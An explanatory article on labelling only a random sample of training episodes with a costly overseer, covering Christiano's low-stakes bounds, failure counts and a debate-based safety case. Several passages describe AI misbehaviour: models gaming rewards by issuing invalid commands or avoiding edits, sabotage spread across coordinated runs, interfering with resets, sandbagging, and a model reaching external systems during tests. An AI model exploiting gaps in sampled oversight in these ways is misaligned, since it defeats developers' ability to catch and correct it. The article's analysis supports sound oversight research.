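# Querying expensive overseers on only a sample of training episodes

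## What it means to label only some episodes

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is often easy, as when a video game keeps its own score or a computer checks a sum. But some attempts take far more time or money to judge than to produce. In those cases, a developer may ask a trusted judge to score only a sample of the attempts, then train the system on both the scored and unscored attempts.

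An agent that writes software might receive a request to add a payment page to an online shop. It reads the existing code, edits files, runs programs and hands in a finished change. One such complete attempt is an episode. The policy is the system being trained, seen as a rule that turns each situation (the request, the code so far, the latest error message) into a next action. An expert programmer then spends an hour reviewing the change, checking whether it does what the customer wanted, whether a colleague could maintain it, and whether it opens a security hole. The programmer gives the change a score, which serves as the reward.

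The expert in this example is the overseer, the source of the trusted judgment. Episodes that the overseer evaluates are labelled, and the rest are unlabelled. The sampling rate, p, is the share of episodes that are labelled. If training takes 100,000 episodes and the expert reviews every one, the reviews take 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of one person's full-time work. At p = 1%, they take 1,000 hours, or about six months. The developer still has the code and test results from the other 99,000 episodes and can, for example, train a reward model, a learned predictor of the overseer's judgment, on the 1,000 labelled episodes and use it to score the rest.

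### Why pay for a costly judge

A developer could instead use a cheaper judge, such as automated tests, which cost almost nothing to run. But an agent rewarded whenever the tests pass can also earn that reward by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the general problem using a robot that cleans offices. Its designers care about how happy the user would be with the work after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so training relies on approximations, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. Amodei and colleagues expected the gap between such approximations and the designers' real goal to worsen unintended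 side effects, which only a thorough reviewer would catch and penalise, and reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

A better judgment usually takes longer. Paul Christiano's writing supplies much of the theory here, and in a profile by Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, he estimated that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision that the machine made in one second. He compared the reviewer to an amateur chess player who can't understand a stronger player's move in a few minutes but can work through the alternatives in a few hours. At some point extra hours stop being enough, because the system knows things that its reviewer does not, so Christiano proposed that the reviewer enlist other AI systems for the groundwork. A person who judges better with the help of AI systems or extra time is called an amplified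 overseer. Using AI assistants makes each evaluation even more expensive, since the developer pays for them as well as the person.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a vocabulary for what the developer gains and loses. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed each proposal on four criteria:

- Outer alignment: would we like a model that really was trying to optimise the objective we trained it on?
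- Inner alignment: does the training procedure produce a model that is in fact trying to achieve that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the procedure without throwing the whole lead away?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

A costly overseer improves outer alignment, because a policy that truly maximised an expert's considered score would be better than one that truly maximised the number of passing tests. But the expense makes training less competitive, sometimes so much that nobody uses the method. Hubinger treats that as a failure too, noting that doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't improve on what would have happened anyway. Sampling keeps the expensive judgment as the objective while requiring developers to pay for only a fraction of it. Sampling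 does much less for inner alignment, since even accurate scores for every episode would show how the model behaved but not what it was trying to do.

One proposal in Hubinger's own survey can also work with a human answering only some of the questions. It trains a model to imitate a human who answers questions with the model's help. According to a footnote, the model can replace the human on a fixed fraction of questions, or do so more often when it is more confident.

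Paying experts once and reusing their labels works well in image classification, because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on which model classifies it. In an essay now available on Arbital as *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explained why this often fails elsewhere. When the space of possible outputs is large, a score applies to the particular output that one system produced, and another system will produce something else. Systems that act in a complex environment also change it in different ways, so they end up in different situations and need different training data. Old scores also become outdated for a single system, because its answers change as it learns.

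The essay uses the example of a system that answers questions. A developer could collect a database of human answers and train the system to reproduce them, but that treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless. It also discourages the system from admitting ignorance when a human would know the answer, or from doing better than the human when the question is easy for a machine. Scoring the system's own answers avoids these faults but requires new scores throughout training. Christiano suggested three ways to manage with fewer human scores: train an evaluator to predict the human's ratings, direct the human's attention to the most informative cases, and learn from unlabelled data as well as labelled data. He described the last two as standard research problems in machine learning, but did not think existing techniques were yet good enough for the uses he had in mind.

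### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning and what it costs

Christiano defined this problem in an informal 2016 essay on what he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The setting is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the learner sees its reward only on labelled episodes. The goal is still for the policy to earn a high reward on all episodes, labelled or not, so a software agent that writes excellent code for reviewed requests and poor code for the rest has failed.

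In the random version of the problem, each episode has a fixed probability of being labeled, whatever it contains. In the active version, the learner requests labels for the episodes where it predicts they will be especially useful. In Kumar's profile, Christiano illustrates the active version with a phone that has just interrupted a call to announce a calendar event. The phone has never done anything like this before and cannot predict whether the interruption was welcome, so it sends the record of that decision to an evaluator, but not the records of thousands of routine notifications.

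A learner in either version can economise on two things, labels and episodes, and saving on one may mean spending more of the other. Christiano proposed adding them up in a single figure:

cost = N + 1000F

The overseer labels F of the N training episodes. Running one episode costs one unit, and we assume that one label costs 1,000 units, so the total cost is N + 1000F units. At a sampling rate p, F equals pN, and the average cost per episode is 1 + 1000p units. That average is 1,001 units if the overseer labels every episode and 11 units if it labels 1% of them.

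| Plan | Episodes (N) | Labelled episodes (F) | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every episode | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100.1 million |
| Label 1%, same number of episodes | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 million |
| Label 1%, five times as many episodes | 500,000 | 5,000 | 5.5 million |
| Label 1%, learn nothing from the rest | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 110 million |

The second plan optimistically assumes that the policy learns as fast from a thousand labels as from a hundred thousand. It costs 91 times less than labelling everything. Sparse labels will probably slow learning down, so the third plan trains on five times as many episodes. The overseer still labels 1% of them, and the total cost is still about 18 times lower than that of full labelling. The slowdown would have to reach a factor of 91 before the savings disappeared.

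The fourth plan shows why sampling saves money only if the learner learns from the unlabelled episodes, or if full labelling was buying more labels than the training needed. The simplest learner throws the unlabelled episodes away and runs an ordinary algorithm on the labelled ones. Amodei and colleagues use it as the baseline and expect it to be very slow. If the ordinary algorithm needs 100,000 scored episodes, then at p = 1% the developer must run ten million episodes to get them. The labels cost the same as before, and the developer also has to pay for running the extra episodes.

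An unlabelled episode still shows what followed from each action, which helps a learner that builds a model of its environment. It also contains easily obtained signals that may track the full evaluation. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot learning from a few detailed human evaluations that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the full evaluation well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well with even less effort. They also thought that a sparse but reliable score might encourage the learner to be open. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a worse guide to the real reward, and a learner that depends on such guides has a reason to keep them accurate. They reported no experiment on this conjecture. They proposed modest tests in which a learner receives its reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple task, such as balancing a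 pole on a cart, to see whether it learns nearly as quickly as it does with rewards on every episode.

The size of the saving depends on the factor of 1000, which is open to some doubt. If a label takes an hour of an expert's time at $150, that factor implies that an episode costs 15 cents to run. If the software agent works for longer and each episode costs $1.50, a label costs only as much as 100 episodes. Labelling 1% of episodes is then about 50 times cheaper than labelling all of them, or about 10 times cheaper if training takes five times as many episodes. With the original factor, the labels and the episodes cost the same at p = 0.1%. Below that rate, most of the money goes on running the policy, so labelling even fewer episodes saves relatively little.

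### From the counterfactual loop to scalable oversight

Christiano's interest in sampling began with a question about supervising deployed systems. People usually distinguish a system that runs without supervision, one that does what a human tells it to, and one that a human watches and can override. He added a fourth arrangement in an essay preserved as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. It consults a human only on heads, and the human may reply long after the decision. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if the coin had come up heads.

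If each decision has a 0.001% chance of being sent to a person, machines that together make a million decisions a day would send about ten. The person could spend an hour on each, which would be impossible if they had to review every decision. Christiano even allowed that the "human" might be a whole democracy, since there is so much time to answer. He kept the probability above zero because the consultations supply data for the predictor and keep the human in practice. He argued that with a strong predictor, any failure of the system is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human would also have made.

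A second essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, brings the idea closer to ordinary machine learning. Developers normally collect labelled data, train a system on it and then deploy the system. The data can go stale as the world changes, or the system can learn a pattern from the data that does not hold in use. In this version of counterfactual oversight, developers label a random subset of the cases the system actually handles and train it on them as they arrive. They choose which cases to label after the system has acted. As long as the learner cannot predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the labelled cases and the others.

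The software agent cannot save its careful work for the changes the expert will review, because no change has been picked when it writes them. Random selection also makes the average score on the labelled episodes an unbiased estimate of the average on all of them. Active selection loses this second property because it deliberately picks unusual episodes. Christiano thought the full procedure excessive for most purposes and doubted that researchers would ever need cryptographic random numbers to choose their training cases, but he wanted to know that a robust solution with little overhead existed for the extreme cases. The guarantee concerns averages, however. At p = 1%, any particular bad episode has a 99% chance of going unreviewed, which is acceptable only where single mistakes do little harm and are recoverable.

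ALBA, Christiano's 2016 proposal for building aligned AI, also samples episodes at random. A human working with the current AI system oversees the training of a more capable one, which then helps to oversee the next. This kind of overseer takes many times more resources to run than the system it trains, so it evaluates each episode only with probability ε, which is equivalent to the sampling rate p.

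Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, brought the problem to a wider audience that year under the name "scalable oversight", and credited his essay for much of the discussion. They meant the case in which the designer can evaluate the true objective but cannot practically do so often. Much later work uses the term for a harder case, in which the outputs are too difficult for any human to judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, return to something near the original sense. In their case, people could still judge the outputs, but the model produces too many of them too quickly.

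Experiments have since given some support to the economics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Ye and Benton matched the results of full expert scoring with a tenth to a third as many expert labels, though their expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person.

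## Checking that mistakes are cheap and recoverable

Sampling is acceptable only where single mistakes do little harm and can be recovered from. Christiano made this condition precise in a 2021 essay. He called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

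The software agent that adds payment pages to online shops probably meets the condition when it works on a test copy of the shop. If a change breaks the checkout, a programmer can restore the old version, and the poor score becomes training data. The agent fails the condition if it has the password to a live customer database with no backup, because a single command could permanently delete all the data.

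A developer can make both judgments by inspecting the agent's surroundings, such as its permissions and backups, without knowing what the agent is trying to do. But those surroundings include the training process. Christiano's condition requires that AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt their training or take control of resources away from people, because retraining would come too late if they did.

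### The definition and the bound

Suppose that the system receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and gives outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T], where T is the total number of decisions. Christiano compares it with an aligned model, one that is about as capable but does what people want. He then defines three quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned model would at every later step.
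- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a limit on how much U[t] can differ between two outputs at the same step, so it is the most that one decision can cost.
- k is the latency: the developer has time to train on everything up to step t before the system makes its decision at step t + k.

The goal is for the system's total utility over T decisions to be within O(ρk√T) of the aligned model's, where O leaves out a constant factor and ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

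Irreversible harm enters the formula through ρ. If an output locks the engineers out of the training system, utility falls for every later step, even if the system behaves perfectly from then on. U[t] attributes all of that loss to that one output.

Suppose T is 100 million decisions, the latency is 1,000 decisions and the worst cost is $5 per decision. The square root of T is 10,000, so, ignoring constants, the bound is 5 × 1,000 × 10,000 = $50 million, or 50 cents per decision. If every decision went as badly as possible, the loss would be $500 million. Over 10 billion decisions, the bound would fall to an average of 5 cents per decision.

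If one decision can cost $10 million and nothing else changes, the bound becomes $100 trillion, or $1 million a decision. The system might never cause such losses, but the bound doesn't rule them out. A single dangerous type of decision is enough to make the bound this large, because ρ depends on the worst decision, not the typical one.

### Why retraining can keep up with a changing world

In counterfactual oversight, developers train a system on the cases it actually handles. Christiano argued that in a low-stakes setting this is enough to cope with changing inputs, so developers do not have to anticipate the difficult ones. If a payment company changes its interface, the agent will write broken code until the developer retrains it on those failures. The total harm is small because each broken payment page does little harm.

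The formal argument compares two histories, one in which every output comes from the aligned model and one in which every output comes from the real system. Start with the aligned history and replace the first output, y*[1], with the real one, y[1], leaving all later outputs aligned. The change in utility is the cost of that decision. Then replace the second output, and so on up to T. The costs add up to the whole difference between the histories:

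total shortfall = sum over all t of ( U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) )

This reduces a question about a long history to a sum over separate decisions, each of which the developer can use for training. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model slightly after each batch of examples. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no low points other than the lowest), SGD keeps the sum at most on the order of √T above what any fixed model would get. This guarantee doesn't assume that future inputs resemble past ones, but it is only useful if some single model would do well on the whole sequence.

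Christiano worked through the case k = 1 and expected larger latencies to behave similarly. His formula now seems to overstate the effect of delay for convex losses. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound of roughly √(T + D), where D is the sum of the delays over all decisions. If every label takes effect k steps late, D is about kT, and the bound grows like √(kT) instead of k√T. In the $5 example, that lowers the bound from $50 million to about $1.6 million. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits the regret into a learning term that does not depend on delay and a drift term that does.

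The difference matters at the scale of a popular product. In Cursor's code editor, the Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported over 400 million requests a day and a wait of 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. The latency is therefore 25 to 33 million decisions. Over a year at that rate, k√T is at least 65 times larger than T, so Christiano's bound is weaker than assuming that every decision goes as badly as possible. The √(kT) form is 1% to 2% of that worst case. Tab is plainly low-stakes even without a formula, since a typical mistake is a distracting suggestion that the user rejects.

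### Counting the failures that sampling lets through

These bounds are too coarse for planning because they leave out constants and assume every decision is scored. Scoring fewer decisions increases the regret. A simpler count gives a practical test for sampled review.

Suppose the software agent sometimes leaves customers' card numbers in a log file, and the overseer labels each episode independently with probability p. The chance that the first n of these failures all go unlabelled is (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up the chances for every n gives the average number of failures that go unseen before the first labelled one:

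(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p)/p

If each episode has a 1% chance of being sampled (p = 1%), an average of 99 failures pass before the overseer sees one. About one time in twenty, 300 or more pass first.

The average number of failures that occur before the overseer sees one doesn't depend on how rare the failure is. Suppose the overseer sees a random 1% of episodes. If one episode in a thousand contains the failure, the overseer sees the first case after about 100,000 episodes. If one in a million does, it takes about 100 million. In both cases, an average of 99 customers' card numbers have already gone into log files by then.

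Because of latency, the policy acts unchanged for another k episodes after the overseer labels a failure (treating each episode as one decision). If a share q of episodes contains the failure, this adds qk failures on average, bringing the expected total to 1/p + qk, including the labelled failure.

| Sampling rate (p) | Failure frequency (q) | Latency (k) | Episodes until the first labelled failure | Failures up to and including it | Failures during the latency |
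|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 million | 100 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |

In the third row, the latency causes ten times as much damage as the sampling, so the developer would gain more from faster retraining than from extra labels.

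The expected harm is the number of failures multiplied by the harm of each. For the first row, that is about $500 if each failure does $5 of harm, and about $1 billion if each does $10 million. The count is also a low estimate, because it assumes that one labelled example is enough to remove the failure. If training needs twenty, about 2,000 failures occur before it has them at p = 1%. The developer incurs this harm again for every kind of failure that needs its own correction.

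### What to check before relying on a sample

The developer first needs to estimate the worst harm that one episode could do, based on what the agent can reach rather than what it usually does. An episode can cause real harm even if it is labeled "training" or "testing". In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its test environments, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

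Reversibility needs a separate check, because backups and refunds can limit the harm from even a large mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) roughly estimates how often agents take actions that can't be undone. It covers 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, by agents built on the company's models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call in isolation, so the estimate would miss harm that emerged over a sequence of calls.

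If each episode contained 100 calls and irreversible calls were spread at random, about 55% of episodes would include at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, though, and most do no more harm than an awkward email. The developer has to find the ones that are seriously harmful, and an overall percentage does not identify them.

Latency should cover the whole loop, from the agent's action to the release of the retrained version, including the wait for review. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fast loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and the company can release a retrained version about every five hours. An expert's careful review will usually take longer. If the payment-page agent completes 10,000 episodes a day and the loop takes a week, k is 70,000.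 If the developer doubles the number of agents without speeding up the loop, k doubles.

Copies of the same policy can also fail together. Suppose 5,000 copies of the agent are running when the payment company changes its interface. All of them may make the same mistake within the hour. The failure frequency q then jumps from one in a thousand to nearly one, and the number of failures during the latency rises from qk to nearly k. A 1% sample would quickly pick up about 50 of the 5,000 failures, but the other 4,950 would already have happened. Recovery may also be harder, because a team that can repair one shop in an afternoon cannot repair 5,000. The developer should therefore judge reversibility for the whole group of copies that could fail at once.

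Finally, a label helps only if the overseer recognises the harm. If the expert notices the card numbers in only half of the affected episodes they review, the effective sampling rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the average number of failures before the first recognised one rises from 99 to 199. An expert who never notices them may give those episodes high scores, training the agent to repeat the mistake. A developer can estimate how often the expert notices failures by planting known ones among the episodes for review.

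### Objections and Christiano's replies

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the √T theorem does not apply to the systems that developers train. Even for convex losses, the guarantee is weak when the learner receives only the score of the output it gave, which is what a label normally provides. For that case, the bound of Ryabchenko and colleagues contains a term that grows as T^(3/4) × √n, where n is the number of adjustable values in the model. At 100 million decisions, this term exceeds T once n passes 10,000, and large language models have billions of such values.

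Christiano acknowledged the gap in the proof but did not think it mattered much. If SGD fails to find the best model, that hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so he would compare the system with the best model that training can find. Anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thought this explanation would provide most of what is needed to prove the bound. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this view, and he was prepared to revise it if new experiments contradicted it.

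That makes the bound plausible for neural networks but doesn't guarantee it. Even if it holds, a system that is nearly as good as the best learnable aligned model could still lose more money than the developer can afford. The developer therefore has to measure failure rates directly, though the bound gives a reason to expect them to fall.

Even a valid bound limits only the total loss, so the losses could come all at once. In the first example, the $50 million bound allows ten million of the worst possible decisions in a row, at $5 each, perhaps after a long stretch of good behaviour. A critic raised this problem with Christiano, adding that the bad stretch might come after deployment, when people would respond too slowly to correct fast systems. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He noted that any machine-learning system may need more data when its inputs change, but that an unaligned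 competitor could get that data from the world without waiting for people. He was fairly optimistic that developers could eventually reduce the human role to answering very simple questions, or remove it.

Harm can also build up through decisions that each look harmless. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand what the steps were for. He concluded that the low-stakes problem was still serious, and that solving it required an objective that accounted for such effects.

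The definition allows for this, because U[t] measures the effect of a decision given everything that came before it. For example, loosening a permission does more harm if it completes a security hole than if it stands alone. Another critic made the related point that one wrong character ruins a working program but hardly matters in one that is already broken. Christiano replied that the overseer should score the marginal effect of each decision, and could choose to penalise the first mistake.

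Both answers leave the overseer with a difficult job, and sampling makes it harder. If five separate changes together create a security hole, the chance that all five are sampled at p = 1% is one in ten billion. An expert who sees only one of them has little reason to object. The developer can help by showing the expert the history of earlier changes along with the sampled one, but the review then takes longer.

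The argument for retraining also assumes that the developer can compute U[t] exactly. Christiano said nobody can, because the best decision may depend on facts that come to light years later. He would accept a system that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what is known at the time. He chose the low-stakes setting to separate finding a good objective from making a system behave well on every possible input. That setting gives the developer time to correct the objective, but somebody still has to notice what is wrong with it.

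Composer provides two examples. Jackson and colleagues discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, since it then avoided a negative score. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until they noticed and changed the reward.

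The discarded commands illustrate a risk of labelling only some episodes. The model's behaviour affected whether an episode received a score, so the model could avoid bad scores without improving. Selecting episodes at random prevents this. Both flaws were fairly easy to detect because they changed statistics that the company could monitor. Those statistics might have improved if the model had instead learned to write code that pleased users but contained hidden faults.

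### A safety case built on the assumption

In some industries, developers must explain why a system is safe before they deploy it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. That safety case depends on the low-stakes assumption.

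The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a research paper with faked results. To prevent it, the developer trains the agent through debate: two AI systems argue about an answer, and a model that simulates human judgment picks the winner. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its policy.
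2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim is the low-stakes assumption, and Buhl and colleagues design the agent's surroundings to make this assumption plausible. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns an output such as a research paper. The developers put the output through several further debates and use it only if it passes all of them. They then reset the data centre so that the agent cannot build on an earlier run.

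The safety case assumes that successful sabotage takes at least some number of bad actions, Z. The argument is that one run contains too few errors to reach Z, even if a hostile and competent agent chose every one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run contains 2,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and Z is 100. An average run then contains 20 bad actions, well short of Z, but an agent that could coordinate across six runs would have 120. Buhl and colleagues recognise that this could happen if the agent interferes with the reset, or if separate runs act in concert without communicating because they share the same underlying model.

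In this design, debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developer retrains the models every k steps. Sampling would weaken the argument considerably. If debates covered a random 1% of actions, an average of 99 bad actions would pass before one was debated, which is almost all of Z in the invented example. A developer who wanted to sample would have to either raise the sampling rate or show that sabotage takes many hundreds of bad actions.

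Buhl and colleagues also extend Christiano's bound to an imperfect objective. The bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where the second term is the cost of mistakes that remain even after successful training. With the earlier figures (T = 100 million, k = 1,000, ρ = $5) and an ε′ of 1%, this term adds $5 million to the original $50 million. At 10 billion decisions, each term is $500 million. Beyond that point, the imperfect objective accounts for most of the bound, and more training on the same objective will not bring the bound below 5 cents a decision.

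Buhl and colleagues do not think their argument is strong with current techniques. One gap is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will not hold back its best strategies during training to stop the developer from reinforcing them. They also limit the argument to settings where it takes many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm. If a few can cause it, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails too, because the harm may be done before the developer can retrain the system.

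## Setting how many episodes to label at random

Once a developer has checked that a single mistake does little harm and can be recovered from, the simplest way to sample is to have the overseer label each episode independently with probability p. The developer still has to choose p and decide how to train on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled episodes.

One option is to train on the labelled episodes alone. Another, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting, is to divide each labelled reward by p and count every unlabelled episode's reward as zero. At p = 1%, a software change the expert scores 1 then counts as 100, because it also represents about 99 others the expert did not review.

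### Right on average, but noisy

Let r be the score that the overseer would give an episode. The weighted reward is r/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average over the coin flips is:

p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r

The weighted reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true one. The price is noise. The square of the weighted reward is r²/p² with probability p, which averages r²/p. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so, writing E for an average over episodes:

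variance = E[r²]/p − (E[r])²

Suppose that the expert scores each software change 0 or 1, and that half of the changes deserve a 1. Then E[r²] and E[r] are both 0.5. At p = 1%, the variance is 0.5/0.01 − 0.25 = 49.75 per episode. Labelling every episode reduces it to 0.25, 199 times smaller. Over 100,000 episodes, labelling only 1% instead of all of them raises the typical error in the average score from 0.16 to 2.2 percentage points.

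The developer can remove about half of this noise by subtracting 0.5 from every score before weighting it. Good changes then score +0.5 and bad ones −0.5, so the average square falls to 0.25 and the variance to 25. That is exactly 100 times the variance with full labelling, as expected with a hundredth of the labels. Subtracting a separate guess for each episode, such as a reward model's prediction, can reduce the noise further.

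If p never changes, the two options differ less than they seem to, because dividing every labelled reward by p just makes each training step 1/p times larger, and the developer can get the same effect by changing the step size. Mitra and Gopalan (2019) note this about their own algorithm in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*. The weights matter when p varies. If the overseer labels 1% of episodes in January and 5% in February, training on the pooled labels without weights counts February's episodes five times too heavily relative to January's.

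### How much performance fewer labels cost

The variance measures the noise in each reward, but the developer wants to know how much worse the policy will be. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) introduced a simple model of this problem, now known as label-efficient prediction. In each of n rounds, a learner consults N candidate strategies and makes a yes-or-no prediction, but it sees the right answer only if it requests a label. (N was the number of episodes earlier, but here it is the number of strategies.) For the software agent, a round might be one coding request, and a strategy might be one fixed way of handling requests.

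Helmbold and Panizza assumed that one of the strategies is always right. The learner follows the majority of the strategies that it has not yet caught in a mistake. When those strategies disagree, it buys a label with probability p. If it buys a label and the majority is wrong, it can discard at least half of the remaining strategies. At p = 1%, the learner makes an average of 99 unlabelled mistakes before each labelled one, as in the earlier card-number example. Starting from 4,096 strategies, it can halve the list at most 12 times, so it makes at most 99 × 12 = 1,188 unlabelled mistakes on average.

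In practice, no way of writing software is always right. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, dropped the assumption of a perfect strategy. They measured the learner's regret, which here is its total loss minus that of the best single strategy in hindsight, and found the best possible guarantee for a fixed number of labels. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* gives a learner that achieves it, up to a constant factor, with a budget of m labels:

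1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability p = m/n.
4. On heads, buy the label, work out the loss of every strategy and divide it by p. Then shrink each strategy's weight by an amount that grows with its weighted loss. On tails, leave the weights alone.

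The expected regret of this learner is at most:

n × √(2 ln N / m)

With 1,000 strategies and 100,000 rounds, the bound works out as follows, where the worst possible loss is 1 per round.

| Labels (m) | Sampling rate (p) | Bound per round | Bound over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.012 | 1,175 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.037 | 3,717 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.118 | 11,754 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.372 | 37,169 |

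Collecting 100 times fewer labels makes the regret bound 10 times larger. For a given number of labels, the bound per episode does not depend on the number of episodes. A developer who runs ten times as many episodes can therefore cut the labeling probability p by a factor of ten without changing the bound on average regret, although total regret can be ten times larger. It makes sense to decide first how many labels the learner needs, and then calculate p from that number.

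The table bounds expected regret, but the regret in a single run can be much higher. The same textbook gives a bound that holds with any chosen probability. For 95% and 1,000 labels, that bound is about 80,000, and the worst possible loss is 100,000. No learner can make its worst-case expected regret shrink faster than 1/√m as the number of labels, m, grows. Even with only two strategies, for any learner with m labels, some sequence of rounds leads to an expected regret of at least 0.14n/√m, or about 440 in the 1,000-label example.

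### What the theorem assumes

The bound on average regret holds under these conditions:

- The learner chooses from a fixed, finite list of strategies. Regret compares it with the best strategy on that list, which may still be bad.
- Every loss lies between 0 and 1.
- The learner knows the number of rounds and its label budget in advance.
- A label reveals how every strategy would have done in that round.
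- The environment may react to past coin flips but cannot predict the current one.

An expert's review of a software change does not show how a different change would have scored, so the fourth condition fails for the software agent. Mitra and Gopalan give a bound for learners that see only the score of the strategy they used. At its largest, the bound is n√(N/m), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 strategies and 1,000 labels, this equals n, so the bound guarantees nothing.

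Neural networks do not fit the first condition either. If we treat every possible setting of a network's parameters as a strategy, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion strategies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Even if labels revealed the score of every strategy, the bound would guarantee nothing until the developer had bought more than 22 billion labels. Trained networks learn from far fewer labels than this, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The theorem also ignores how the policy's actions affect the situations it meets later. The square-root rule is therefore a reasonable first guess for planning, but the developer has to test it.

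Some problems need fewer labels than the worst case. Mitra and Gopalan's bound for the original problem shrinks when the strategies' losses vary little over time. If their measure of variation is a hundredth of the number of rounds, the bound falls by a factor of ten (again ignoring constants and logarithms), which makes up for using 100 times fewer labels. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) studied a learner that must keep its regret near √n, which takes a number of labels proportional to n in the worst case. If one strategy is clearly better than all the others, roughly √n labels are enough, but the learner has to request labels more often when the strategies disagree, which is a form of active selection.

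### A better judge or more labels

So far we have assumed that the judge is fixed, but a developer with $100,000 might choose between 50,000 labels at $2 each from a quick reviewer and 500 labels at $200 each from a careful expert. Suppose that the quick reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and the expert 2% of the time, and that both make their mistakes at random.

If a judge flips a share e of its verdicts at random, good episodes pass with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, while the noise in each verdict stays about the same. To detect a signal that is half as strong, we need four times as many labels. A noisy label is therefore worth (1 − 2e)² of a perfect one:

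| Judge | Labels | Random error (e) | Value of each label | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reviewer | 50,000 | 20% | 0.36 | 18,000 |
| Careful expert | 500 | 2% | 0.92 | 461 |

The quick reviewer wins by a factor of 39, and would still win with an error rate of 45%. (The comparison leaves out the cost of running 50,000 episodes instead of 500.)

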